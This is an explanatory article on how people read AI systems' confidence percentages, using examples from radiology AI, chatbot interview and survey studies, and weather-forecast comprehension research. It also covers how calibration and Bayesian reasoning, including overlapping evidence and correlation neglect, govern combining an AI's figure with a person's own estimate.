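# How people interpret an AI system's confidence percentages and combine them with their own judgement

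## What does an AI system report when it says "87 percent"?

Many AI systems attach a number to their output. A program that reads chest X-rays may print "pneumonia: 87 percent", and a chatbot may end an answer with a confidence figure out of 100. This number is the system's stated confidence. The person who receives it usually has a view already. Researchers in medicine, economics and computer science study how people interpret the number and combine it with their own judgement.

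After taking the history and examining a patient with a cough and a fever, a doctor thinks pneumonia is 30 percent likely. She then opens the X-ray, and the AI system displays 87 percent. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, put 227 professional radiologists in much the same position. For part of the experiment, an algorithm trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays gave them the probability that the patient had each of several conditions.

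The doctor's 30 percent is her prior, the probability she gives to pneumonia before she sees the AI's output. Her posterior is the probability she settles on afterwards. The base rate is how common pneumonia is in the patient's group. If 10 of every 100 people who walk into the clinic with a cough have pneumonia, the base rate is 10 percent. The doctor's prior is higher because she has already heard something in this patient's chest. If she had known only that the patient walked in with a cough, the base rate would have been the sensible prior.

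It often helps to restate a probability as odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30 percent is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, and 87 percent is odds of 87 to 13, or about 6.7. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log odds, are −0.85 and 1.90, and an even chance has log odds of zero. The same rise in percentage points can change the odds by very different amounts. A seven-point rise from 50 to 57 percent takes the odds from 1 to 1.3, while one from 92 to 99 percent takes them from 11.5 to 99. Bayes' rule, the theorem for how evidence should change a belief, works by multiplying odds.

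The doctor's trust in the system is separate from her reliance on it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) credits Lee and See with the most commonly accepted definition of trust, a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals. Reliance is observable behaviour, in this case whether her decision follows the AI's output. A person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Experiments do not always separate the two. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues use a decision that matches the AI's recommendation as a proxy for trust, although a participant might have reached the same decision alone.

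Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These terms suit advice that is plainly right or wrong better than they suit a percentage. If the 87 percent is accurate and the doctor treats every patient who gets it, about 13 in 100 of those patients will not have pneumonia. Calling those decisions over-reliance would judge her by how the cases turned out, when she had only a probability at the time.

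### Three numbers that look alike

The figure beside the word "pneumonia" may be the probability that the condition is present, as it was for the radiologists in the experiment. It may also be the probability that the system's answer is correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence this way for language models. For a yes-or-no question, the two probabilities are the same when the answer is "yes", but they add up to 100 percent when it is "no". So 87 percent confidence in "no pneumonia" means a 13 percent probability of pneumonia, and a hurried reader who takes in only the number will wrongly think pneumonia is likely. If a system instead picks pneumonia from five possible diagnoses with 40 percent confidence, the other four share the remaining 60 percent, and the single figure doesn't show which of them is the next most likely.

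Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right, so it is the same for every case. Behzad and colleagues studied it separately from confidence in individual predictions. Their participants judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from a program that was right 80 percent of the time. One group learned the 80 percent figure before starting, and another saw the program's confidence in each prediction. The researchers picked the cases so that the confidence was suitably low in half of the program's errors and misleadingly high in the other half. Seeing the confidence in each prediction gives people a way to distinguish between predictions that overall accuracy alone does not, but it can also mislead them.

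Accuracy also depends on the base rate. In the clinic where 10 of 100 coughing patients have pneumonia, a program that outputs "no" for every patient is 90 percent accurate but detects no cases. If the doctor's 87 percent were an accuracy figure, the doctor's program would be less accurate than this one.

### Where the percentage comes from

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, and its percentage is a by-product of the sorting. In a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, the percentage can be the share of trees that vote for a category. A neural network instead ends with a raw score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into percentages. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. With a raw score of 1.9 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, the result is

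e^1.9 / (e^1.9 + e^0) = 6.69 / 7.69 = 0.87.

Softmax returns positive numbers that add up to 100 percent for any input, so an output of 87 percent doesn't by itself show that 87 in 100 such patients are ill. Developers can correct the percentages afterwards. Temperature scaling, one of the methods that Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) cover in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, divides the raw scores by a constant chosen to bring the percentages closer to the observed frequencies. If the constant is 2, the same X-ray gets 72 percent instead of 87, but the ranking of patients doesn't change.

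Some medical products display a number that looks like a percentage but is not a probability. Hologic, a maker of mammography equipment, sells software that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, based on how suspicious the worst spot in the images looks compared with a database of proven cancers. In *Understanding Case Scores in 3D™ AI CAD*, Kshirsagar and Smith (2024), both at Hologic, state that the score is not a probability of malignancy and calculate how often women with high scores have cancer. Among 100,000 American women at screening, about 510 have breast cancer. About 164 of these would score between 76 and 100, as would 4,234 women without cancer. So about 1 in 27 women in the top band has cancer, which is under 4 percent. A radiologist who read a score of 87 as an 87 percent probability would overestimate the chance of cancer about twentyfold.

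Hologic's score has no percent sign, but a rival product, iCAD's *ProFound AI* (2023), labels findings with percentages such as "85% Certainty of Finding". The maker describes these as relative scores that represent the algorithm's confidence, yet *Contrast-Enhanced Mammography and Deep Learning-Derived Malignancy Scoring in Breast Cancer* describes them as the estimated probability of malignancy. If researchers who publish on the software read the scores this way, busy clinicians can hardly be expected to interpret them better. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, argue that radiology scores have no shared meaning. The scales differ between makers, the method is often proprietary, and a software update can change what a given score stands for. In their example, a program scores from 0 to 1, and only 2 percent of the women who score 0.2 or higher have cancer.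 If the scores were accurate probabilities, at least 20 percent of these women would have it.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can provide a percentage in other ways. Such a model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the answer is a single word such as "yes", the probability of that word can serve as the confidence. Longer answers need a rule for combining many token probabilities into one figure, and the figure depends on the rule. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested ten such methods in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, including a plain average and the maximum. A model may also divide its probability between "pneumonia" and "lung infection", so that each phrase looks doubtful even though their combined probability is high. Outsiders cannot use these methods with many commercial models, because the companies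 do not let them see the token probabilities.

Measuring agreement among repeated answers needs no such access. The user, or the software around the model, asks the same question many times and counts how often each answer appears. If 87 of 100 answers name pneumonia, the confidence is 87 percent. Better versions group the answers by meaning before counting. Yang and colleagues estimate that some methods need extra computation equal to 2 to 20 times that of a single answer, or more. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will score 100 percent.

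The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the typical form, in which the model writes an answer and then a line such as "Confidence: 80". Kumaran and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and found that it forms an internal signal of confidence right after the answer and retrieves it at the point where it must state a number, rather than making the number up on the spot. When the researchers copied the internal state at that point from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The written figure also carried information that the token probabilities did not. It is less clear what that information is about. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment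 More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that written confidence predicted whether a model would later keep its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

Developers also combine these methods. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, averages the written confidence of the repeated answers that agree with the majority. An 87 on a screen looks the same whichever method or mix of methods produced it.

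### Calibration, and telling sick from healthy

However a system produces its percentages, they can be tested for calibration. A system is calibrated if its percentages match frequencies, so that 87 in 100 of the cases to which it gives 87 percent turn out to have the condition. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a calibrated weather forecaster: it rains on 60 percent of the days for which the forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of rain. Nobody can check calibration on one patient, who either has pneumonia or does not. Calibration also doesn't determine a single right number for each case. A different calibrated forecaster might give only a 30 percent chance of rain for the same day. Similarly, a system that uses only the X-ray and one that also uses the blood tests could give quite different percentages for the same patient, and both could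 be calibrated.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have a disease, and three systems assess all 100.

| System | Percentage reported | Patients who get it | Of these, with the disease | Calibrated? | Chance that a sick patient gets a higher number than a healthy one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30 | 100 | 30 | Yes | 50% |
| Sorting | 90 | 20 | 18 | Yes | 79% |
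| | 15 | 80 | 12 | | |
| Inflated | 99 | 20 | 18 | No | 79% |
| | 40 | 80 | 12 | | |

The constant system gives every patient the base rate, 30 percent. It is perfectly calibrated, since 30 in 100 of those patients are ill, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat. Simeone (2026) proves in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that any predictor that always returns the base rate is calibrated. Such a predictor lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher numbers to cases with the condition than to cases without it. The last column measures discrimination, with ties counted as half. Statisticians call this measure AUROC, and a value of 50 percent is no better than chance.

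The inflated system sorts the patients exactly as well as the sorting system does, but its figures are too high. This is dangerous for a newcomer, because 40 percent looks like a serious risk when the true rate in that group is 15 percent. Someone who has followed enough cases can learn to read 99 as 90 and 40 as 15. Experience doesn't help with the constant system, because it gives every patient the same figure. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) makes the same comparison with two rain forecasters. One always forecasts 50 percent and is perfectly calibrated. The other is nearly always right but misses calibration by two points on some days, and anyone planning a picnic should prefer it.

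According to a review cited in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), 63 percent of predictive models came with a figure for discrimination and only 36 percent with one for calibration. Calibration matters more to a person who has to act on "87 percent", because a model can rank cases well and still give inaccurate percentages.

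Simeone shows that someone who has only a calibrated percentage to go on does best, on average, by taking it at face value and acting on it. The doctor also has her own estimate of 30 percent, and the history and examination behind it, so knowing that the AI's percentage is calibrated isn't enough for her to decide what to believe.

People who receive such a number may misread it. Even among the eight chatbot users whom Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?*, some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. People may also combine the number incorrectly with what they already believe. A doctor who understands what 87 percent means could still replace her own estimate of 30 percent with the system's, settle halfway at about 58, or stay close to 30. The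 right choice depends in part on how much of the system's evidence she had already taken into account.

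## What do people think the percentage means?

Warren and colleagues, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, held their eight interviews in March 2025 with Americans who used AI tools daily or weekly. The interviewees saw mock-ups of a phone screen on which a chatbot answered questions about a medicine's side effects. One reply had a high confidence rating and the next a low one, sometimes in words and sometimes as percentages (85% and 30%).

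All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the rating meant. They took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source the chatbot cited. One 23-year-old woman thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people changed their interpretation during the interview, so they may not have had a settled idea of what the number meant. Most of the eight still preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because percentages seemed more exact.

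### Acting on an answer marked 87 percent

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the usual starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, and gets an answer marked 87 percent. If the number is a calibrated chance of being correct, about 13 in 100 answers marked this way are wrong. That error rate is high enough to justify checking a drug dose in the leaflet or with a pharmacist.

A user who thinks that 87 percent of the answer is accurate would expect the dose to be nearly right, and might take it. But a wrong dose can be far off. Warren and colleagues wrote a wrong answer to this question for a later experiment, and its starting dose was 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. If the answer were eight instructions for looking after a plant, the same user would expect seven to be right and one to be wrong, and might stop checking after finding one mistake.

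Someone who thinks that 87 percent of the answer comes from the cited source would trust the answer about as much as she trusts the source. If the source is a well-known hospital, she would assume the dose came from the hospital and see no need to open the page. But the chatbot may have misread the page, or the page may not exist. One interviewee had followed chatbot links to websites that didn't exist.

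The most dangerous misreading is probably that the chatbot has already checked its answer, because users who believe this may skip the check that would catch an error. They would treat 87 percent as a pass mark and act on every such answer, including the 13 in 100 that are wrong. Warren and colleagues also mention people who took confidence to mean agreement among sources. These people would read 87 percent as near-consensus among independent experts, even when the agreement is only among repeated answers from one model.

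### What eight interviews can support

Eight interviews can show that an interpretation exists, but not how many people hold it. Warren and colleagues give no counts, and counts would not have helped much. If four of eight randomly chosen users held an interpretation, the 95 percent confidence interval for its share among all users would be 16 to 84 percent. An interpretation that one user in ten holds would also have a 43 percent chance of not coming up among eight randomly chosen users (0.9^8 = 0.43). These eight were not a random sample. All were between 16 and 29 years old and used AI regularly, and three were under 18.

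For the second part of the study, the researchers used the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. In this May 2025 survey, 79 percent thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 59 percent thought so for everyday matters such as recipes. Nearly 95 percent checked chatbot answers some of the time but not always, mostly by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common methods. The researchers did not ask people what they thought such a rating meant, so we can't tell from the survey how common the interviewees' interpretations are.

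The third part was an experiment with 5,151 American adults in June 2025. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of six displays:

- no indicator at all
- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
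- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons of the sources
- source icons plus a sentence, for example that plant experts agree on the advice

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust and overall impression again.

Before they knew, people trusted percentages least of the six displays. Trust was 0.13 standard deviations higher for labels and 0.16 higher for source icons, both below the 0.2 that counts as a small effect. Trust in the bubble, the source icons with a sentence and the bare answer did not differ reliably from trust in percentages. Source icons also left a better overall impression than percentages, by 0.18 standard deviations. No two displays differed reliably in judged accuracy.

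The level of confidence made little difference either. Across the four displays that showed a level, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers 3.62, and the researchers found no sign that the gap depended on the display. This is odd if people read the number as the chance that an answer is correct. An answer with a 30 percent chance of being correct is probably wrong, but the low-confidence answers scored closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate". Participants may have misunderstood the indicator, disbelieved it or not noticed it. They saw only one answer and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study it.

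Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a detectable effect on their trust. Those who had seen a right answer then trusted the chatbot 1.9 standard deviations more than those who had seen a wrong one. The level of confidence still had a small effect. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 of a point among people shown high confidence and by 0.41 among those shown low confidence.

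Of the three parts, only the interviews cover what people think the number means. Larger studies of that question are about other percentages, most often the chance of rain.

### "30 percent of what?"

American mass-media weather forecasts have included a chance of rain since 1965. In 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). Respondents could choose between rain for 30 percent of the time, in 30 percent of the region, or on 30 percent of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10.

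About two-thirds of the New Yorkers surveyed said that a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow meant it would rain on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, only between a fifth and a third chose that answer, and the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 percent of the time. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, some people said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A young woman in Amsterdam thought the number described how much rain would fall.

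Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the confusion on a missing reference class, which is the set of cases that a percentage is a percentage of. "A 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" refers to a single day and doesn't specify whether the 30 percent is of days, hours, square kilometres or meteorologists, so people choose whichever class makes sense to them. The paper's other example is a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters.

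The chatbot users were also guessing what the percentage was a percentage of. An unexplained 87 percent could mean that 87 percent of answers with that score are correct, that 87 percent of the statements in this answer are correct, or that 87 percent of its text came from a source. Some misreadings also replace doubt with certainty. Reading a 30 percent chance of rain as rain for 30 percent of the time implies that it will certainly rain, and reading 87 percent as the share of an answer that is accurate implies that the answer is certainly mostly right.

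Years of exposure to such forecasts help only a little. Gigerenzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.2 between how much of their lives people had lived with percentage forecasts and whether they chose the days. Fifteen years after the street survey, Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, put almost the same question to a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany. Only 23 percent chose the days, and 47 percent chose the region. Among 144 experts at the German weather service, 77 percent got it right.

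*Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) raises a good objection to these figures, arguing that people avoid the correct option because it is badly worded. About a third of 92 Americans rated the phrase "30% of the days like tomorrow" as absolutely incomprehensible. The researchers then gave 114 others a new correct option, which said it would rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", where the ensemble is a set of computer simulations. Among those who picked one of the listed answers, 67 percent chose the correct one, up from 53 percent in an earlier study with the old wording.

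Part of that improvement may not be real. In a pilot study, 29 percent of people thought the new wording referred to forecasters, not simulations. The main study had no separate option about forecasters, so someone who believed that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain could have picked the "correct" answer. On a second question that avoids this problem, 73 percent understood that it might not rain at all. That is much better than the German result, although the participants were online workers, younger and better educated than most Americans. About a quarter were still sure it would rain. Across the studies, at least a sizeable minority misread the forecast, and whether a majority did depended on the country and the wording of the question.

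Misreading a forecast doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56 percent among those who thought the percentage referred to days, 54 among those who thought it referred to time, and 51 among those who thought it referred to the region. Someone who expects rain for most of the day and someone who thinks rain is likely will both take the umbrella. A chatbot user who believes the answer has already been checked is worse off, because she wouldn't check it herself, whatever the percentage.

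### Mistaking a chance for a share

Election forecasts are a closer parallel to the user who thinks that 87 percent of an answer is accurate. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, others the candidate's chance of winning, and others both. The researchers calculated that 55 percent of the vote corresponded to an 87 percent chance of winning.

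People who saw the 55 percent share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote on average. Those who saw the 87 percent chance expected 64.6 percent, a landslide. Among everyone who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6 percent predicted a vote share within a point of that number, so they seem to have mistaken the chance for a share.

That rate may not carry over to chatbots, because voters are used to seeing vote shares as percentages, whereas hardly anyone has seen a figure for how much of an answer is accurate. People may also understand a number but adjust it. Those who saw the 87 percent chance put the candidate's likelihood of winning at only 69.9 percent. Westwood and colleagues think that some confused the 87 percent with the vote share, but point out that others had reason to discount it, since forecasters had been overconfident about the 2016 presidential election.

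Teachers use AI-detection software to check whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay, but the percentages are easy to confuse because different products measure different things. Turnitin's percentage is the amount of text that a language model probably wrote, according to its *How should I review the AI Writing report?*, so 87 percent means that most of the essay looks machine-written. GPTZero's percentage is its confidence in a verdict on the whole document, so 87 percent for "AI" means that AI probably wrote the entire essay. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* warns customers that "6% AI" does not mean that 6 percent of the document contains AI text. A University of Southern California help page uses both kinds of percentage in one sentence, saying that when Turnitin reports that AI generated 40 percent of a text, it is 98 percent confident of that.

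*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises developers to translate confidence values into concepts people already understand, because displaying a value doesn't necessarily help them interpret it. Gigerenzer and colleagues propose adding a sentence that names the reference class. For a chatbot, it might read, "Of every 100 answers we mark 87 percent, about 87 are correct." GPTZero already explains a score of 79 percent in a similar way, by referring to documents with similar predictions.

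Such a sentence would rule out the misreadings that came up in the interviews, but somebody still has to choose which class of answers it describes. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 87 percent. It gets 810 of the 900 answers on general topics right, but only 60 of the 100 about drug doses. In total 870 are correct, so the sentence is true, but the person asking about labetalol has a 60 percent chance of getting the right dose.

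## How should the percentage be combined with one's own estimate?

The doctor's prior is 30 percent, and the screen shows 87. Suppose she correctly reads the 87 as the chance that this patient has pneumonia, and the system is calibrated. Her new estimate should then depend on the base rate behind the AI's percentage and on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. The screen shows neither.

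### Turning a percentage into evidence

Bayes' rule in odds form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a blood result is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, that result multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four. The doctor's odds would go from 0.43 to 1.7, a probability of 63 percent.

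The AI's 87 percent can't go straight into this formula, because it is already a posterior. A classifier learns from a sample of past patients, and its percentages reflect how common the disease was in that sample as well as what the X-ray shows. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, point out that the likelihood ratio does not depend on the base rate, as long as the sick and healthy patients in the sample are typical of sick and healthy patients in general. So the doctor can recover it by dividing the base rate out:

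likelihood ratio = AI's odds ÷ odds of the base rate.

If half the patients in the sample had pneumonia, the base-rate odds are 1 and the likelihood ratio is 6.7. Multiplying that ratio by the doctor's prior odds of 0.43 gives posterior odds of 2.9, or a probability of about 74 percent.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose the sample had 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients, and 87 of the sick and 13 of the healthy got a score of 87 percent. That is 8.7 percent of the sick and 1.3 percent of the healthy. Among 1,000 patients like the one in front of the doctor, 300 are sick and 700 are healthy. If the same shares get this score, about 26 sick and 9 healthy patients will have it, so about 74 percent of the patients with this score (26 of 35) are sick.

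If only 10 percent of the sample had pneumonia, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9, the likelihood ratio is 60, and the doctor should end at about 96 percent. It takes much stronger evidence to get from 10 percent to 87 than from 50 percent to 87, and the doctor should adjust her estimate according to that strength. If 95 percent of the sample had pneumonia, an 87 would count against it, and she should lower her estimate from 30 percent to 13.

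Chen and colleagues give a formula for converting a percentage from one base rate to another. For example, 87 percent in a sample where half the patients have pneumonia becomes 43 percent in a clinic where 10 percent do. The conversion leaves the likelihood ratio at 6.7, so the doctor should still end at 74 percent, as long as she divides by the base rate that goes with the percentage on her screen.

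### What the two have in common

All of these answers assume that the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's among the sick and among the healthy. In the count, sick patients like the doctor's got a score of 87 as often as other sick patients did, and likewise for healthy patients. The assumption is roughly right if the AI has only the X-ray and the doctor has only the history and the examination. It is unlikely to be exactly right, because severe pneumonia is easier both to hear in the examination and to see on the X-ray.

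*Quantifying the incremental value of deep learning* (2020) applies the formula to lung cancer. The prior came from a risk calculator and the likelihood ratio from a program that reads CT scans. If such a calculator already accounts for nodule size and the program also responds to it, multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio will count size twice.

In the extreme case, the AI has all the doctor's evidence and more. If it has also read her notes, its 87 percent already takes account of the cough, the fever and whatever she heard in the chest, and she should adopt it. Or the doctor may have all the AI's evidence and more. Suppose that before settling on 30 percent she had looked at the X-ray, seen the same shadow the AI picked up, and known from last year's X-ray that it was an old scar. The AI's number then adds no new evidence, and she should stay at 30. This holds only if she can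 read an X-ray as well as the AI can, since she could look at the image and still miss evidence in it.

| How the evidence is related | Doctor 30%, AI 87% | Both 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, AI's base rate 50% | 74% | 98% |
| Independent, AI's base rate 10% | 96% | 99.8% |
| The AI has all the doctor's evidence and more | 87% | 87% |
| The doctor has all the AI's evidence and more | 30% | 87% |
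| Simple average, whatever the evidence | 58.5% | 87% |

The percentage alone therefore doesn't determine the answer. A simple average always falls between the two estimates, but the right answer may lie outside them, as the 96 percent does.

The last column shows the effect of agreement. If the doctor and the AI each reach 87 percent from a 50 percent start on independent evidence, the odds are 6.7 × 6.7, or about 45, and the probability is 98 percent. If they use the same evidence, the second estimate adds nothing and the probability stays at 87 percent. Two low estimates can also combine into a high one. Where 10 percent of patients have the disease, two independent estimates of 30 percent make it 62 percent likely, because each estimate is above 10 percent and is therefore evidence for the disease.

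*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. After two independent flags it is 83.1 percent, which may well be enough to start treatment, though one flag would not have been. If both flags came from the same shadow on the same image, the second would add no information and the chance would stay at 6.5 percent.

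### Partial overlap

Most real cases fall between independence and complete overlap. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models them by splitting evidence into cues, small separate pieces of information such as a fever or a shadow on an X-ray. Each cue raises or lowers the log odds. Since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, the person's log odds and the AI's log odds are each the sum of the contributions from their own cues. The overlap coefficient λ is the fraction of the AI's cues that the person also has. If the AI has ten cues and a doctor has five of them, λ is 0.5.

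In the basic version of the model, both sides start from 50 percent. The doctor's log odds are −0.85 and the AI's are 1.90. With no overlap she should add them, which gives 1.05, or the 74 percent from before. With some overlap, adding them counts the shared cues twice. She can't subtract the shared cues, because she sees only the AI's total. The best she can do is to give each total a weight:

combined log odds = w_H × (doctor's log odds) + w_A × (AI's log odds)

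w_H = (τ_H − λτ_A) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

w_A = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A).

Here τ_H and τ_A are the capabilities of the human and the AI, meaning how informative each one's cues are in total. When all cues are equally informative, capability is proportional to the number of cues.

If the two are equally capable, both weights reduce to 1/(1 + λ). With half overlap, each weight is two-thirds, the combined log odds are 0.70, and the doctor should end at about 67 percent. The formulas also reproduce the extreme cases, in which one has all of the other's cues. If the AI is twice as capable as the doctor and she has half of its cues, those must be all the cues she has, so the weights are 0 for her and 1 for the AI. The weights are reversed if she has all of the AI's cues plus others of her own.

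When the base rate isn't 50 percent, Kong and colleagues add its log odds once, separately from the evidence on either side. Suppose the doctor and the AI both started from 10 percent. If their evidence is independent, the combined estimate is again 96 percent, but with half overlap it falls to 81. That is lower than the AI's own 87, even though the doctor's findings had raised her estimate from 10 percent to 30. She shares half of the AI's cues, and those alone should have raised her estimate to about 46 percent. It reached only 30, so her remaining cues probably pointed away from pneumonia.

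If the AI's percentage is calibrated and its evidence is independent of the doctor's, she should give the percentage the same weight whether the AI is weak or strong. A calibrated AI that gets little information from an X-ray will rarely give a percentage as high as 87, but when it does, she should count it as much as an 87 from any other calibrated source. The AI's capability affects the weights only through how much its evidence overlaps with hers.

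### Ignoring the overlap

Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. In the model, a person who does this adds the two log odds at full weight. When half the evidence overlaps, she ends at 74 percent instead of 67, which may not change what she does. More overlap can leave her worse off than if she had never seen the AI's number.

Suppose the doctor has 35 equally informative cues, enough to be right about 76.0 percent of patients. The AI has ten cues, nine of which she also has. If she used the one new cue properly, she would be right about 76.3 percent of patients. If she instead adds the AI's log odds to her own, she gains the new cue but counts the nine shared ones twice. When those nine are misleading, they mislead her twice as much, so her accuracy falls to 75.1 percent.

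A more accurate AI can reduce the doctor's accuracy more than a less accurate one. If the overlap stays at 90 percent while the AI goes from no cues to ten, the doctor's accuracy with its help falls from 76.0 to 75.1 percent, because she already has nearly all the information the AI gains and counts it twice. Beyond ten cues, the new information starts to offset the double counting, and her accuracy returns to 76.0 percent when the AI has 28 cues. From about 38 cues onwards, the AI alone is more accurate than the doctor with its help.

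Kong and colleagues derive these turning points for any amount of overlap. The table shows the results of their formulas for a doctor who is right 76.0 percent of the time when working alone, sees patients who each have a 50 percent chance of disease, and ignores the overlap completely.

| Overlap | Doctor alone is most accurate | Doctor with AI is most accurate | AI alone is most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
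| 30% | Never | AI accuracy below 86.2% | AI accuracy above 86.2% |
| 50% | Never | Below 81.6% | Above 81.6% |
| 90% | Below 73.6% | 73.6% to 76.8% | Above 76.8% |
| 100% | Below 76.0% | Never | Above 76.0% |

The doctor does worse with the AI's help than alone only when she already has more than half of the AI's cues. As the overlap grows, the range in which the pair does better than either one alone narrows from both sides. If she weighted the evidence correctly, the pair would never do worse than either one alone. So when it does, the cause is how she combines the evidence.

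Making the AI more capable doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If the doctor has 40 of the 100 cues that exist for a kind of case, and an AI picks up cues at random, she will already have 40 percent of the AI's cues on average, whether it picks up 10 or 50. To reduce the overlap, developers would have to give the AI kinds of information that doctors lack.

The model also includes trust as a number that multiplies the AI's weight. Too little trust can partly cancel correlation neglect. In the example with half overlap, a doctor who ignored the overlap but scaled the AI's log odds down by a little under a fifth would reach 67 percent by luck. If she scaled them down by half, a weak AI would harm her only when the overlap was above 75 percent. But too little trust is harmful when the AI is strong. Kong and colleagues estimate that the chatbot users in their data gave the AI only about a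 quarter of the weight they should have.

### The value of the information and the cost of misusing it

Amin and colleagues separate what the AI has to offer from what people do with it. They prove that

effect of the AI's help = value of its information − cost of misusing it.

The value is how much better a person would do by combining everything perfectly than by using her own best judgement without the AI. The loss is the average distance between her conclusion and the one she should have reached. The result holds for a family of error measures that includes squared error, under which the loss in a single case is the squared difference between the probability she settles on and the one she should have settled on.

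In the example with half overlap, the right answer is 67 percent. A doctor who ignores the overlap and goes to 74 has a squared error of about 0.005, measured from that answer. Averaging the two percentages to get 58.5 gives about 0.007. Ignoring the AI and staying at 30 gives 0.136, about 26 times the error from double-counting. Ignoring the overlap, known as correlation neglect, is therefore a fairly small mistake here compared with giving the AI no weight. But when the doctor already has all the AI's evidence, the AI's percentage adds no information, so the doctor should stay at 30, and any move towards 87 adds error.

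How much an AI's information helps a particular person may depend little on how good the AI is on its own. In the example of the rare disease, each flag alone was nearly useless for deciding on treatment, but the two together were valuable. An AI that reads X-rays very well may add almost nothing for a radiologist who sees the same things in them. Published accuracy figures can't distinguish between these cases because they measure the AI alone.

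Amin and colleagues also model overlapping cues when the person estimates a quantity instead of answering yes or no. As in the yes-or-no model, an AI always helps someone who ignores the overlap if the overlap is below one half, and a weak AI harms her if it is above. This is only weak confirmation, since the same six people wrote both papers and the models share most of their assumptions. The models differ at high overlap. In the quantity model, when a person's prior knowledge of the quantity is as precise as her evidence, the team is never the best option once the overlap exceeds 75 percent.

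### Why calibration is not enough

A doctor is unlikely to know what share of the AI's cues she has. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, for yes-or-no decisions, essentially no rule for combining the two estimates works without that knowledge, even if both she and the AI are calibrated.

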